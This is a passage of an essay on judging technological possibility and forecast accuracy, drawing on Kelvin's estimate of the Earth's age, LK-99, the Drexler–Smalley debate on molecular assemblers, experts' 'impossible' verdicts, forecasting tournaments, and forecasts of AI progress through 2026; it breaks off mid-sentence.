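Kelvin took the temperature to rise by about 36°C per kilometer of depth. With a typical diffusivity of 1.2 square millimeters per second, the formula gives about 100 million years. To allow for uncertainty in the measurements, he gave a range of 24 million to 400 million years. He later favored about 20 million. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

Kelvin's error came from an unstated assumption that the Earth's interior is rigid, so that heat can leave it only by conduction. Better measurements would not have corrected it, since the same calculation with the best modern values gives 24 million to 96 million years. The law behind the calculation, conservation of energy, was also sound. Kelvin's former assistant John Perry challenged the assumption of rigidity in 1895. He calculated that if the rock flows beneath a solid lid 50 kilometers thick,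 it keeps bringing heat up to the lid, and the measured temperatures then fit any age up to two or three billion years.

Kelvin thought the Earth's interior was rigid because studies of tides in the solid Earth showed that at least its outer 1,500 kilometers are as stiff as steel. But tides come and go within hours, and rock can be stiff for hours and still flow over millions of years. Perry pointed to cobbler's wax, which Kelvin himself used in a demonstration where bullets sank and corks rose through a layer of it within a year. In his published reply, *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, Kelvin attacked a different suggestion of Perry's, that rock conducts heat better when it is hot.

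Knowing about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within, would not have changed Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age much. In 100 million years conduction can draw heat from only the outermost 100 kilometers or so, as American Scientist points out, and the radioactive heat released there is too small to make much difference. Many accounts, including *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), nevertheless say that he went wrong because he did not know about it. His separate estimate for the Sun, at most 100 million years, was wrong because he did not know about nuclear fusion. The agreement between the two estimates probably made him more confident, although they were wrong for different reasons.

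### LK-99 and the missing alternative

Arguments for feasibility have hidden premises too. In July 2023 a team based in Seoul announced that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure. A superconductor carries current with no resistance. Irving (2026), in *Physicists Just Set a New World Record For Superconductors*, explains that known superconductors need either extreme cold or extreme pressure. As of August 2026, those that work at room temperature still needed extreme pressure, according to Posch (2026), in *Superconducting Temperature Record Set At Ambient Pressure*.

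No known law forbids a superconductor that works at room temperature, so the claim that LK-99 was one could have been true. *Superconductor Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O showing levitation at room temperature and atmospheric pressure and mechanism* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reported that the material's resistance fell sharply when it cooled below 104.8°C, that it repelled magnetic fields strongly, and that a piece of it partly floated over a magnet. Superconductors do all of this, and the team concluded that LK-99 was one. That conclusion depended on the paper's false claim that nothing else could explain the magnetic readings.

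The chemist Prashant Jain recognized the temperature at which the resistance of LK-99, a claimed room-temperature superconductor, dropped sharply. Copper sulfide changes its structure at about 104°C, and its resistance falls sharply as it cools past that point. Garisto reported in Nature in August 2023 that the recipe for LK-99 leaves plenty of spare copper and sulfur. A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences made one sample with 5% copper sulfide and another with 70%, and only the second showed the drop. Derrick VanGennep, a former physicist, imitated LK-99's floating with a graphite pellet and some iron filings.

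Habamahoro, Bontke and colleagues (2023), in *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99*, separated the possible causes by making LK-99 with the original recipe, LK-99 without copper sulfide, and copper sulfide alone. The copper sulfide alone reproduced the sudden changes in resistance and magnetism, while the LK-99 without copper sulfide showed neither change and hardly conducted. They also noticed that one of the published magnetic readings was stronger than a perfect superconductor could produce, so superconductivity would not have explained it.

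Theory had briefly seemed to support the claim. In *Origin of correlated isolated flat bands in copper-substituted lead phosphate apatite* (2023), Griffin calculated that LK-99 would have flat bands, energy ranges in which electrons move slowly and interact strongly. Several families of high-temperature superconductors have similar features, but a material can have flat bands without superconducting. Griffin also noted that the flat bands appeared only when the copper sat in the less stable of two positions in the crystal. *Comment on "Origin of correlated isolated flat bands"* (2023) used a more accurate method and found one full band and one empty band, the pattern of an insulator.

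The failure of LK-99 is weak evidence against other materials being room-temperature superconductors. In August 2023, an advisor could fairly have said that room-temperature superconductivity was possible but that LK-99 was very unlikely to be an example of it.

### Drexler and Smalley on molecular assemblers

Experiments settled the LK-99 question within weeks, but Drexler's dispute with the chemist Richard Smalley was about machines that nobody could yet build or test. These machines, called molecular assemblers, would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bond where the designer wants. Drexler proposed using this principle in desktop factories that could build a vast range of products, including more factories. Smalley, a Nobel laureate, had written in 2001 that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world" (quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating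 Machines*). *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the letters in which they debated the idea.

Smalley first objected that an assembler would need fingers to control every atom in a reaction, and that these fingers, being made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers and would move whole molecules, whose atoms are bonded to one another. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, already do precise chemistry without fingers.

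Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water and cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. An assembler that worked in water could make only roughly what living things make, he argued, and one that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". He added that pushing two molecules together does cause a reaction, but usually not the intended one.

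Drexler answered that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes, and that holding molecules in place prevents most unwanted reactions because the wrong molecules never meet. He proposed handling errors and broken parts with safety margins and spare components, which he had analyzed in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. Smalley was unconvinced and expected the reactions that work reliably under mechanical control to form "a very, very short list".

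The dispute depended on the length of that list. Drexler's margins protect a design against parts that shake or break, but they do not help if the reaction a part must perform does not exist. He assumed, without saying so, that enough reliable reactions exist. The ribosome does not prove this, because it shows only that molecular construction is possible in water from a limited set of ingredients. Smalley's unstated assumption, also unproven, was that precise control requires either fingers or something like an enzyme in a liquid. In the end, he treated Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as an admission that the idea could not work. But a design that nobody has shown to work may still be possible, and chemists could find out only by testing the reactions one at a time. On the evidence in these letters, an advisor should say that no known law forbids assemblers, but that whether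 engineers could build them is an open question.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Newcomb and Kelvin were far too confident because they gave too little weight to the chance that their own arguments were wrong. Ord and colleagues show how to include it. Let X be the outcome and let A mean that the argument about it is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

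An argument gives only the first factor, the chance of X if the argument is sound. Suppose that this is one in a million, that the argument has a 5% chance of being flawed, and that X has a 10% chance if it is:

$$0.000001 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.05 \approx 0.005$$

The total is about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the argument's estimate of one in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so refining that estimate would barely change the total. Checking the argument for flaws would be more useful.

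Ord and colleagues devised this in response to the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist put the odds of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below $10^{-40}$, but no one can be that sure of an argument. A safety analysis for an earlier collider used about 30 steps to estimate the risk at less than two in a billion per year. If each step had just a one in 10,000 chance of error, the analysis would have a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

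That analysis was flawed because it counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without accounting for the fact that nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. Two researchers found the flaw after the collider had run for five years, and their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so if the argument fails, the probability of X returns to what it would have been without the argument. Base rates can help estimate that probability.

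To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model of the particular case and its calculations. As evidence that simple slips are common, they cite a finding that about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal contained errors. But Newcomb and Kelvin had sound theories and correct calculations, and still went wrong because their models were wrong. The model behind the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 was also wrong. The bomb's designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had ignored the contribution of one isotope of lithium.

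For a perpetual motion machine, both factors in the flaw term are tiny. Conservation of energy has passed every test in laboratories and machines for well over a century, so an argument that applies it correctly is very unlikely to be flawed. If the law did fail somewhere, it would probably be under conditions very different from those in an inventor's workshop, where wheels and magnets have always conserved energy. If each factor is one in a million, the flaw term is one in a trillion. An advisor can call such a machine impossible once it has checked that the device has no hidden source of energy. A clock that runs on changes in air pressure, for example, really works and can look like perpetual motion.

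For a scaling estimate, the chance of a flaw and the chance of the outcome given a flaw are both much larger, because a better design invalidates the estimate and may make the outcome quite likely. A reader in 1903 might have given Newcomb's argument a 30% chance of being flawed, and human flight by known means a one-in-three chance if it was. Multiplying these gives flight a 10% chance, even if it had no chance on Newcomb's reasoning.

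The same formula lowers the estimated chance of success for a machine that looks almost certain to work. Suppose a design analysis gives the machine a 99% chance of working, but there is a 30% chance that the analysis is flawed, in which case the machine has only a 5% chance of working. The overall chance is then about 71%. If a project needs two such machines and their chances are independent, the chance that both work is about 50%.

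## How often experts have wrongly called things impossible

Newcomb and Kelvin appear on a familiar list of eminent people who ruled out something true. Judging how often experts are wrong when they say "impossible" requires knowing what they actually said and how many other dismissals turned out to be right. Without that information, someone who reads the list could easily conclude that such experts are usually wrong, and so could an AI advisor trained on many retellings.

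### Rutherford and Szilard

On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Nine years later a team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor.

Reports of Rutherford's speech differ on how much he ruled out. In the Times version reproduced by Today in Science History, his claim has no time limit. In *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of forty years of argument about atomic energy, the claim applies only "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". In a third version, from a 1939 biography, he adds that we are "not likely ever" to control atomic energy to a commercially valuable extent.

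The claim about present means was correct. In 1932 two of Rutherford's colleagues, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the method would return about one six-millionth of the energy put in. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) compares the method to running an engine on antimatter made at CERN, the particle physics laboratory.

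The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a London newspaper. He recalls in *Reminiscences* (1968) that he was crossing Southampton Row when he thought of a way around the problem. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each split could cause two more, and a large enough lump would keep the reaction going without anyone supplying the energy to fire a particle at each atom.

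Szilard did not know which element could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. He first suspected beryllium, because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong and made beryllium look unstable. He then tried indium, which also failed. On December 21, 1938, he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent because he could not make the process work. That same month, two chemists in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, the first clear sign that uranium nuclei were splitting. Szilard heard the news in January and sent a telegram to cancel his letter.

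Leo Szilard, who was right that chain reactions were possible, had given up on them just as the evidence arrived. Rutherford had become less dismissive by January 1936, when he said in a lecture that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could produce them in quantity with little energy.

If Rutherford did say "ever", he mistook an obstacle to one method for an obstacle to all of them. The essay *Technology Forecasting* calls this typical of pessimists, who focus on a single scenario even though only one route has to work for a technology to succeed. An AI advisor could make the same mistake by quoting an expert's verdict on a particular method as if it applied to the goal.

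### Fermi and Wilbur Wright

Enrico Fermi, who led the Chicago team, is on the list for a remark he made in early 1939. Szilard had asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to warn Fermi that uranium might sustain a chain reaction, and Rabi reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if we may die of it.

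According to Szilard, Fermi had thought of the idea independently and discussed it at a private meeting in Washington. He soon set up his own experiment, which showed that splitting uranium does release neutrons. A 10% estimate followed by an experiment is not a wrong dismissal. "Nuts!" and "remote possibility" were much worse, because a listener who heard only those words would have put the chance far below 10%.

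The evidence about Wilbur Wright is weaker. In a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, he said that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that men would not fly for 50 years. The brothers flew in 1903. Wilbur was recalling a private remark from seven years earlier, and it made a good story for an audience of aviation enthusiasts.

### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke tried to explain such mistakes in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). The Fabius Maximus website reprinted two of its chapters in 2017, as *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* and *Arthur C. Clarke: use your imagination to see the future*.

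Clarke calls it a failure of nerve when someone has all the relevant facts but cannot accept where they lead. In 1926 a professor named Bickerton argued that nothing could be shot to the Moon. He calculated that escaping the Earth takes 15,180 calories per gram, while nitroglycerin supplies fewer than 1,500. But other fuels hold more energy than nitroglycerin, and only the payload has to escape the Earth, as rocket pioneers had already worked out. In 1941 the astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a round trip to the Moon would need a million tons at takeoff for each pound of payload. Clarke puts the real figure at about one ton. Campbell's mathematics was correct, but he had chosen a wasteful route and an acceleration so low that the rocket would burn most of its fuel working against gravity.

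A failure of imagination happens when someone reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that we could never know what the stars are made of. Scientists later proved him wrong with the spectroscope, which identifies elements from their light.

An advisor can guard against a failure of nerve by searching for published work that answers the objection, as Campbell could have done. A search won't prevent a failure of imagination, because the relevant fact hasn't been discovered yet, so the only protection is to leave some probability that such a fact exists.

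It can be hard to tell which kind of failure a case was, even in hindsight. Clarke classes Rutherford's mistake as a failure of imagination, because nobody knew about fission in 1933. But Szilard, without knowing about fission, described the kind of reaction that would work, and so did the Soviet physicist Lev Landau in 1934.

Clarke also turned his examples into a law, which holds that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he says it is impossible, he is "very probably wrong". This is a claim about frequencies, and Clarke offered no count to support it. His own record shows the opposite danger of expecting too much. In an article from about 1970 on life in 2001, he accurately predicted home screens connected to a global electronic library. But he also expected ultra-intelligent machines, probably by 2001, and suggested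 that within a few decades we could breed animals, perhaps from chimpanzees, to work as household servants.

### The argument over the cases

Toby Ord used the stories of Rutherford, Fermi and Wright in *The Precipice* (2020). He concluded that when eminent scientists confidently reject a technology, we should be skeptical of the technology but not bet our lives against it, because "their track record just isn't good enough for that".

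Eliezer Yudkowsky had used the same three cases in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) to argue that not knowing how to do something feels the same whether the breakthrough is 50 years away or two. He grants that people also correctly said powered flight was decades away when it was, but claims that nobody could have told the two situations apart while living through them.

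In *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), Michael Aird agrees with much of this but doubts that the cases support it well. He makes these objections:

- Rutherford's remark helped to cause the discovery that refuted it, because it provoked Szilard. Ord writes that Szilard had his idea "the very next morning", but admits in a footnote that the timing is disputed.
- Fermi may have been well calibrated, even though the outcome he gave 10% came about.
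- Wright may have embellished the story, misremembered it or simply been venting his frustration in 1901.
- Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell all draw on the same small set of cases, which suggests that they borrowed from one another or from a common source.

One commenter replied that if dismissing a discovery as impossible can provoke someone to make it, technology is even harder to predict than Ord and Yudkowsky said. Another pointed out that Fermi lacked most of the information he needed to settle the question, whatever number he gave. Both points are fair, but they support the claim that forecasting is hard, which Aird did not dispute.

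The sources support most of Aird's doubts. The timing of Szilard's idea is even less certain than Ord's footnote suggests. According to the BBC's *A Point of View*, Szilard told the story twice with slightly different details, and Badash and colleagues place a visit to Rutherford's laboratory between the newspaper report and the walk. Rutherford is still a fair example of an expert whose pessimism, at least as newspapers reported it, went beyond his evidence. Fermi's case works better as a warning against vague words, and Wright's is too poorly documented to be strong evidence.

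Aird's most important objection is about selection. History contains thousands of forecasts, so anyone who searches for four embarrassing ones will find them. They would be almost as likely to succeed if experts were right 99% of the time as if experts were right 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to one, and the four cases provide almost no evidence about which rate is nearer the truth.

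### The missing denominator

The error rate of "impossible" verdicts is the number of wrong verdicts divided by the total number of verdicts. A list of famous mistakes gives at most the numerator. A book that describes 20 wrong dismissals doesn't show whether experts made 25 dismissals in all and were wrong 80% of the time, or made 2,000 and were wrong 1% of the time.

Correct dismissals are hard to count because they rarely make good stories. Szilard once visited Rutherford to propose a scheme in which alpha particles would knock protons out of light elements and the protons would then split lithium. Rutherford correctly rejected it because he knew that far too few of the particles would hit anything. Szilard later told a friend that he had been thrown out of the office. People are more likely to remember Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" than this correct rejection.

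Two better-known dismissals, of cold fusion and the EmDrive, have also held up, although a reader who followed Clarke's law would have backed both inventions. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a jar of heavy water. Physicists objected that fusion on that scale should have released enough neutrons to kill anyone in the room, and other laboratories could not reproduce the effect reliably. The EmDrive, proposed by the engineer Roger Shawyer, was a closed metal cone filled with microwaves that supposedly produced thrust without expelling anything, which would violate conservation of momentum. A NASA group reported a tiny thrust in 2016, but by 2021 a team in Dresden had traced the apparent thrust to measurement errors such as heat distorting the apparatus.

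The history by Badash and colleagues comes closer to a full count for one question, atomic energy, because it records what scientists on both sides said before 1939. The doubters included Robert Millikan, Albert Einstein, Arthur Eddington and Niels Bohr, who said in 1936 that the goal seemed to get more remote as knowledge advanced. Rabi, who took Fermi's 10% seriously in 1939, had sided with Rutherford in 1933. But Frederick Soddy, Francis Aston, Vladimir Vernadsky and Frédéric Joliot-Curie expected success, so even this case is poorly summarized as "the experts said it was impossible."

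People who believed atomic energy was possible were often wrong about how or when it would arrive. In 1900 a chemist wondered whether disks of radium would soon light bicycles, and in 1933 a Berlin physicist put his hopes in experiments that used lightning to accelerate particles. J. B. S. Haldane thought that atomic energy would come, but only after travel to the Moon. Someone who had backed every optimistic proposal would have been wrong about nearly all of the methods, even though atomic energy did prove possible.

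Historians study early opinions about atomic energy because it worked, so even this history cannot give a general error rate. The rate also depends on which dismissals are counted, which is the reference class problem again. Experts have been right almost every time if the count includes every rejected perpetual motion machine, but their error rate must be higher if it includes only dismissals that other serious scientists disputed. For any chosen set, the number of known errors can rise over time but not fall, because later inventions may refute dismissals that look correct today but cannot vindicate those already refuted.

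How much an advisor discounts an expert's claim that something is impossible should depend on the expert's reason. The objection to the EmDrive rested on conservation of momentum, which any version of the device would violate, while Rutherford's objection to atomic power rested on the poor aim of one kind of machine.

### What reviews of old forecasts have measured

Several researchers have scored whole sets of forecasts rather than hand-picked examples. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright had a panel judge 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues tested whether accuracy was affected by the forecasting method, the time horizon and seven other attributes. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military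 Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti had ten senior US Army scientists score 81 forecasts for about 2020, taken from works of the 1990s, including a novel.

| Review | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | The panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50% overall, about 80% for computers and communications |
| Fye and colleagues | The event came within 30% of the predicted span, so 7 to 13 years for a 10-year forecast | 38–39% for up to 10 years ahead, 14% for longer |
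| Kott and Perconti | Some country had a fully tested system, a product on sale or one in trial use | "Quite high" |

The results differ partly because the studies used different standards. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed somewhere, and they gave partial credit. Fye and colleagues also required the date to be right. *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (New Space Economy, 2026) summarizes a larger study that Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, prepared for the Pentagon. Her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and was able to check 1,055 of them. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than random guessing.

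Fye and colleagues found that events forecast from expert opinion were the most likely to happen, while forecasts based on numerical trends were the most accurate about timing. Forecasters were also as likely to expect an event too late as too early, so the record gives an advisor no reason to shift every predicted date in one direction.

Scores for individual futurists depend heavily on who scores them. On the blog Andy Hinesight, a futurist reports a score of about 67% for himself and his colleagues, and says that Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for himself. In 2022 Dan Luu checked futurists from Wikipedia's list and found poor records for all those he could assess. The same year, Holden Karnofsky judged that the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein had done fine.

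None of these reviews measures how often experts are wrong when they call something impossible. They mostly score predictions that something would happen, so the errors they record are closer to wrongly accepting a claim than to wrongly dismissing one. Kott and Perconti even reworded hedged forecasts as definite ones. If an author wrote that a technology might be available by 2020, given enough progress, they scored the statement that it would be available by then.

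Kott and Perconti describe one older study that did include negative forecasts. The 1981 study listed 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would occur and nine would not. By 2011, five of the 18 predictions had proved wrong. Kott and Perconti do not say how many of the five were negative, so the error rate for the negative forecasts could be anything from zero to 56%. Predicting that something will not happen within 30 years is also a much weaker claim than calling it impossible.

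To measure the error rate properly, researchers would have to record claims of impossibility as experts make them, including the dull ones, and check the outcomes decades later. Forecasting tournaments do something similar on a shorter timescale, but forecasters give probabilities instead of calling outcomes "impossible".

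## How forecasters have done on outcomes without precedent

Forecasting tournaments come closer to a fair count, because the organizers write the questions before anyone knows the answers and then score all of them. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, included many questions about things that had never happened. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists debated and made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

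### Four surprises in AI

In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares this result and three test scores with the probabilities the two groups gave them in 2022.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
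| Gold level at the olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How bad these forecasts were depends on whether they count as four mistakes or one. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about one in 500 by the experts'. But the outcomes were linked, because better language models raise scores on every test at once. If the other three were certain to accompany the least likely one, the chance of all four would be 2.3% by the superforecasters' figures and 8.6% by the experts'. The truth is somewhere between these two cases. The combination was about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as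 under the superforecasters' on the first assumption, and about 4 times as likely on the second.

### Too much hope for climate technology

The same people expected too much progress on hydrogen and on removing carbon dioxide from the air. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

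A physical argument would not have helped much here, because companies were already making green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from air. Forecasters had to judge how fast costs would fall and capacity would grow, which depends on building expensive plants and finding customers. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were much too low for AI and still too high for climate technology, so the tournament gives an advisor no reason to become more optimistic about technology in general.

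Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual in the tournament did not beat either of two simple rules: predicting no change, and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the medians still did not beat the trend rule, and there was only weak evidence that they beat the "no change" rule.

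### How a rule that missed every surprise can still score well

"No change" did very well in the tournament even though AI changed so much. The institute's explanation is that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly.

Suppose forecasters answer 40 yes-or-no questions about unusual events, and four of the events happen. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, squares the difference between each forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower totals are better.

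| Forecast for every event | Penalty for the 36 that did not happen | Penalty for the 4 that did | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 3.24 | 3.6 |
| 25% | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

The 0% rule misses all four events but still scores better than a forecaster who gives every event a 25% chance. A forecaster who knows only that such events happen one time in ten does better than both. The tournament's two findings are therefore compatible, because precedent can work well across a long list of questions yet fail badly on the few where the situation is changing, which may be the ones a user most wants to know about.

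The choice of score also matters. A logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster based on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so the penalty is infinite if even one event occurs after a forecast of 0%. The good record of the "no change" rule therefore supports giving many events low probabilities, but not probabilities of zero.

### The 2025 survey

AI enthusiasts made quite different errors in a one-year forecast. The website AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed the answers. Most respondents had worked on or studied AI, though usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

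| | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
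| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, and the rest missed by between 7 and 20 points. The benchmarks were a little easier to forecast than the table suggests, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the score on FrontierMath to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7% around the time of the survey. Even so, a "no change" forecast would have been further off on every benchmark and on revenue. It would have been much more accurate than the forecasters on public concern, because the share of worried Americans barely changed.

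The revenue error shows that extending a past trend fails when growth speeds up. The respondents who explained their forecasts often expected revenue to double or triple, in line with earlier growth, but it grew 4.8-fold. Their forecasts were too low partly because the survey gave them an outdated figure for OpenAI. But even tripling the correct starting figure, about $6.4 billion, gives only $19.2 billion.

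The survey doesn't allow a fair comparison between AI enthusiasts and superforecasters, because it covered one year instead of three and took place after ChatGPT, when forecasters had much more of a trend to extend. Within the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected them later.

### AI help with biology

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk that its models help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The median forecast was a 30% chance that the rating would rise from "medium" to "high", and it did.

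A model could qualify for the higher rating either by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat or by giving much better help to someone with only basic training. Many forecasters argued that the first was too hard, and Epoch AI thinks they were right, but they underestimated the second. Rutherford may likewise have assumed that because one way of producing atomic power wouldn't work, no other way would.

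Epoch AI says this matches a study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much language models would help. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute describes asking 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

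The forecasters underestimated the models' ability. Nobody can tell yet whether the 0.3% or the 1.5% risk estimate was accurate, and a single year without an epidemic would hardly distinguish between them. But underestimating ability could still have affected the risk estimates, because anyone who thought the abilities were many years away would have used the lower figure for too long. OpenAI's rating is weaker evidence than a test score, since the company applies its own criteria to its own models.

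### Forecasts that 2026 overtook

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, whose Millennium Prize forecasts also assumed slower progress than occurred, has since made more forecasts that are already out of date. In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The forecast was too low, but the leap was smaller than it looked because, as a commenter on the post pointed out, the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the earlier leading models had solved one each and three different problems between them.

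The panel's next miss was on the time horizon, a measure devised by the research group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that it completes 80% of the time. In spring 2026 the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey had closed.

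Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists more cases. In late 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a problem like the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd chose which forecasts to revisit, so his list can't give an error rate, but he also explains his own mistakes. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On many benchmarks, going from 10% to 20% is about as large a step as going from 2% to 4%, but he had expected the score to go from 10% to only 12%.

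Todd also reports a case where precedent was a good guide. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and it hasn't. But AI's scores and AI companies' revenue rose much faster than forecasters expected. A user who asks about "AI progress" may mean any of these, and the best method for forecasting one can fail badly for another.

### Revised opinions are not outcomes

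Forecasters have revised their views in response to these misses. In spring 2026, LEAP repeated a 2025 question about how much AI will matter by 2040, using a ten-level scale on which level 8 is as important as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. LEAP also asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it did happen by then, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

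The AI Futures Project, the group behind the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, has moved its forecasts much further. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI replacing a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The same month, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

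None of this shows that superhuman AI is coming in 2027. A revised forecast reflects someone's interpretation of the evidence, and the revision can go too far. Several revisions may also rest on the same piece of evidence. The biggest influence on the AI Futures Project was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model had given that less than a 4% chance.

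Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes both the 1.7 and what follows from it. He first endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind for these reasons, among others:

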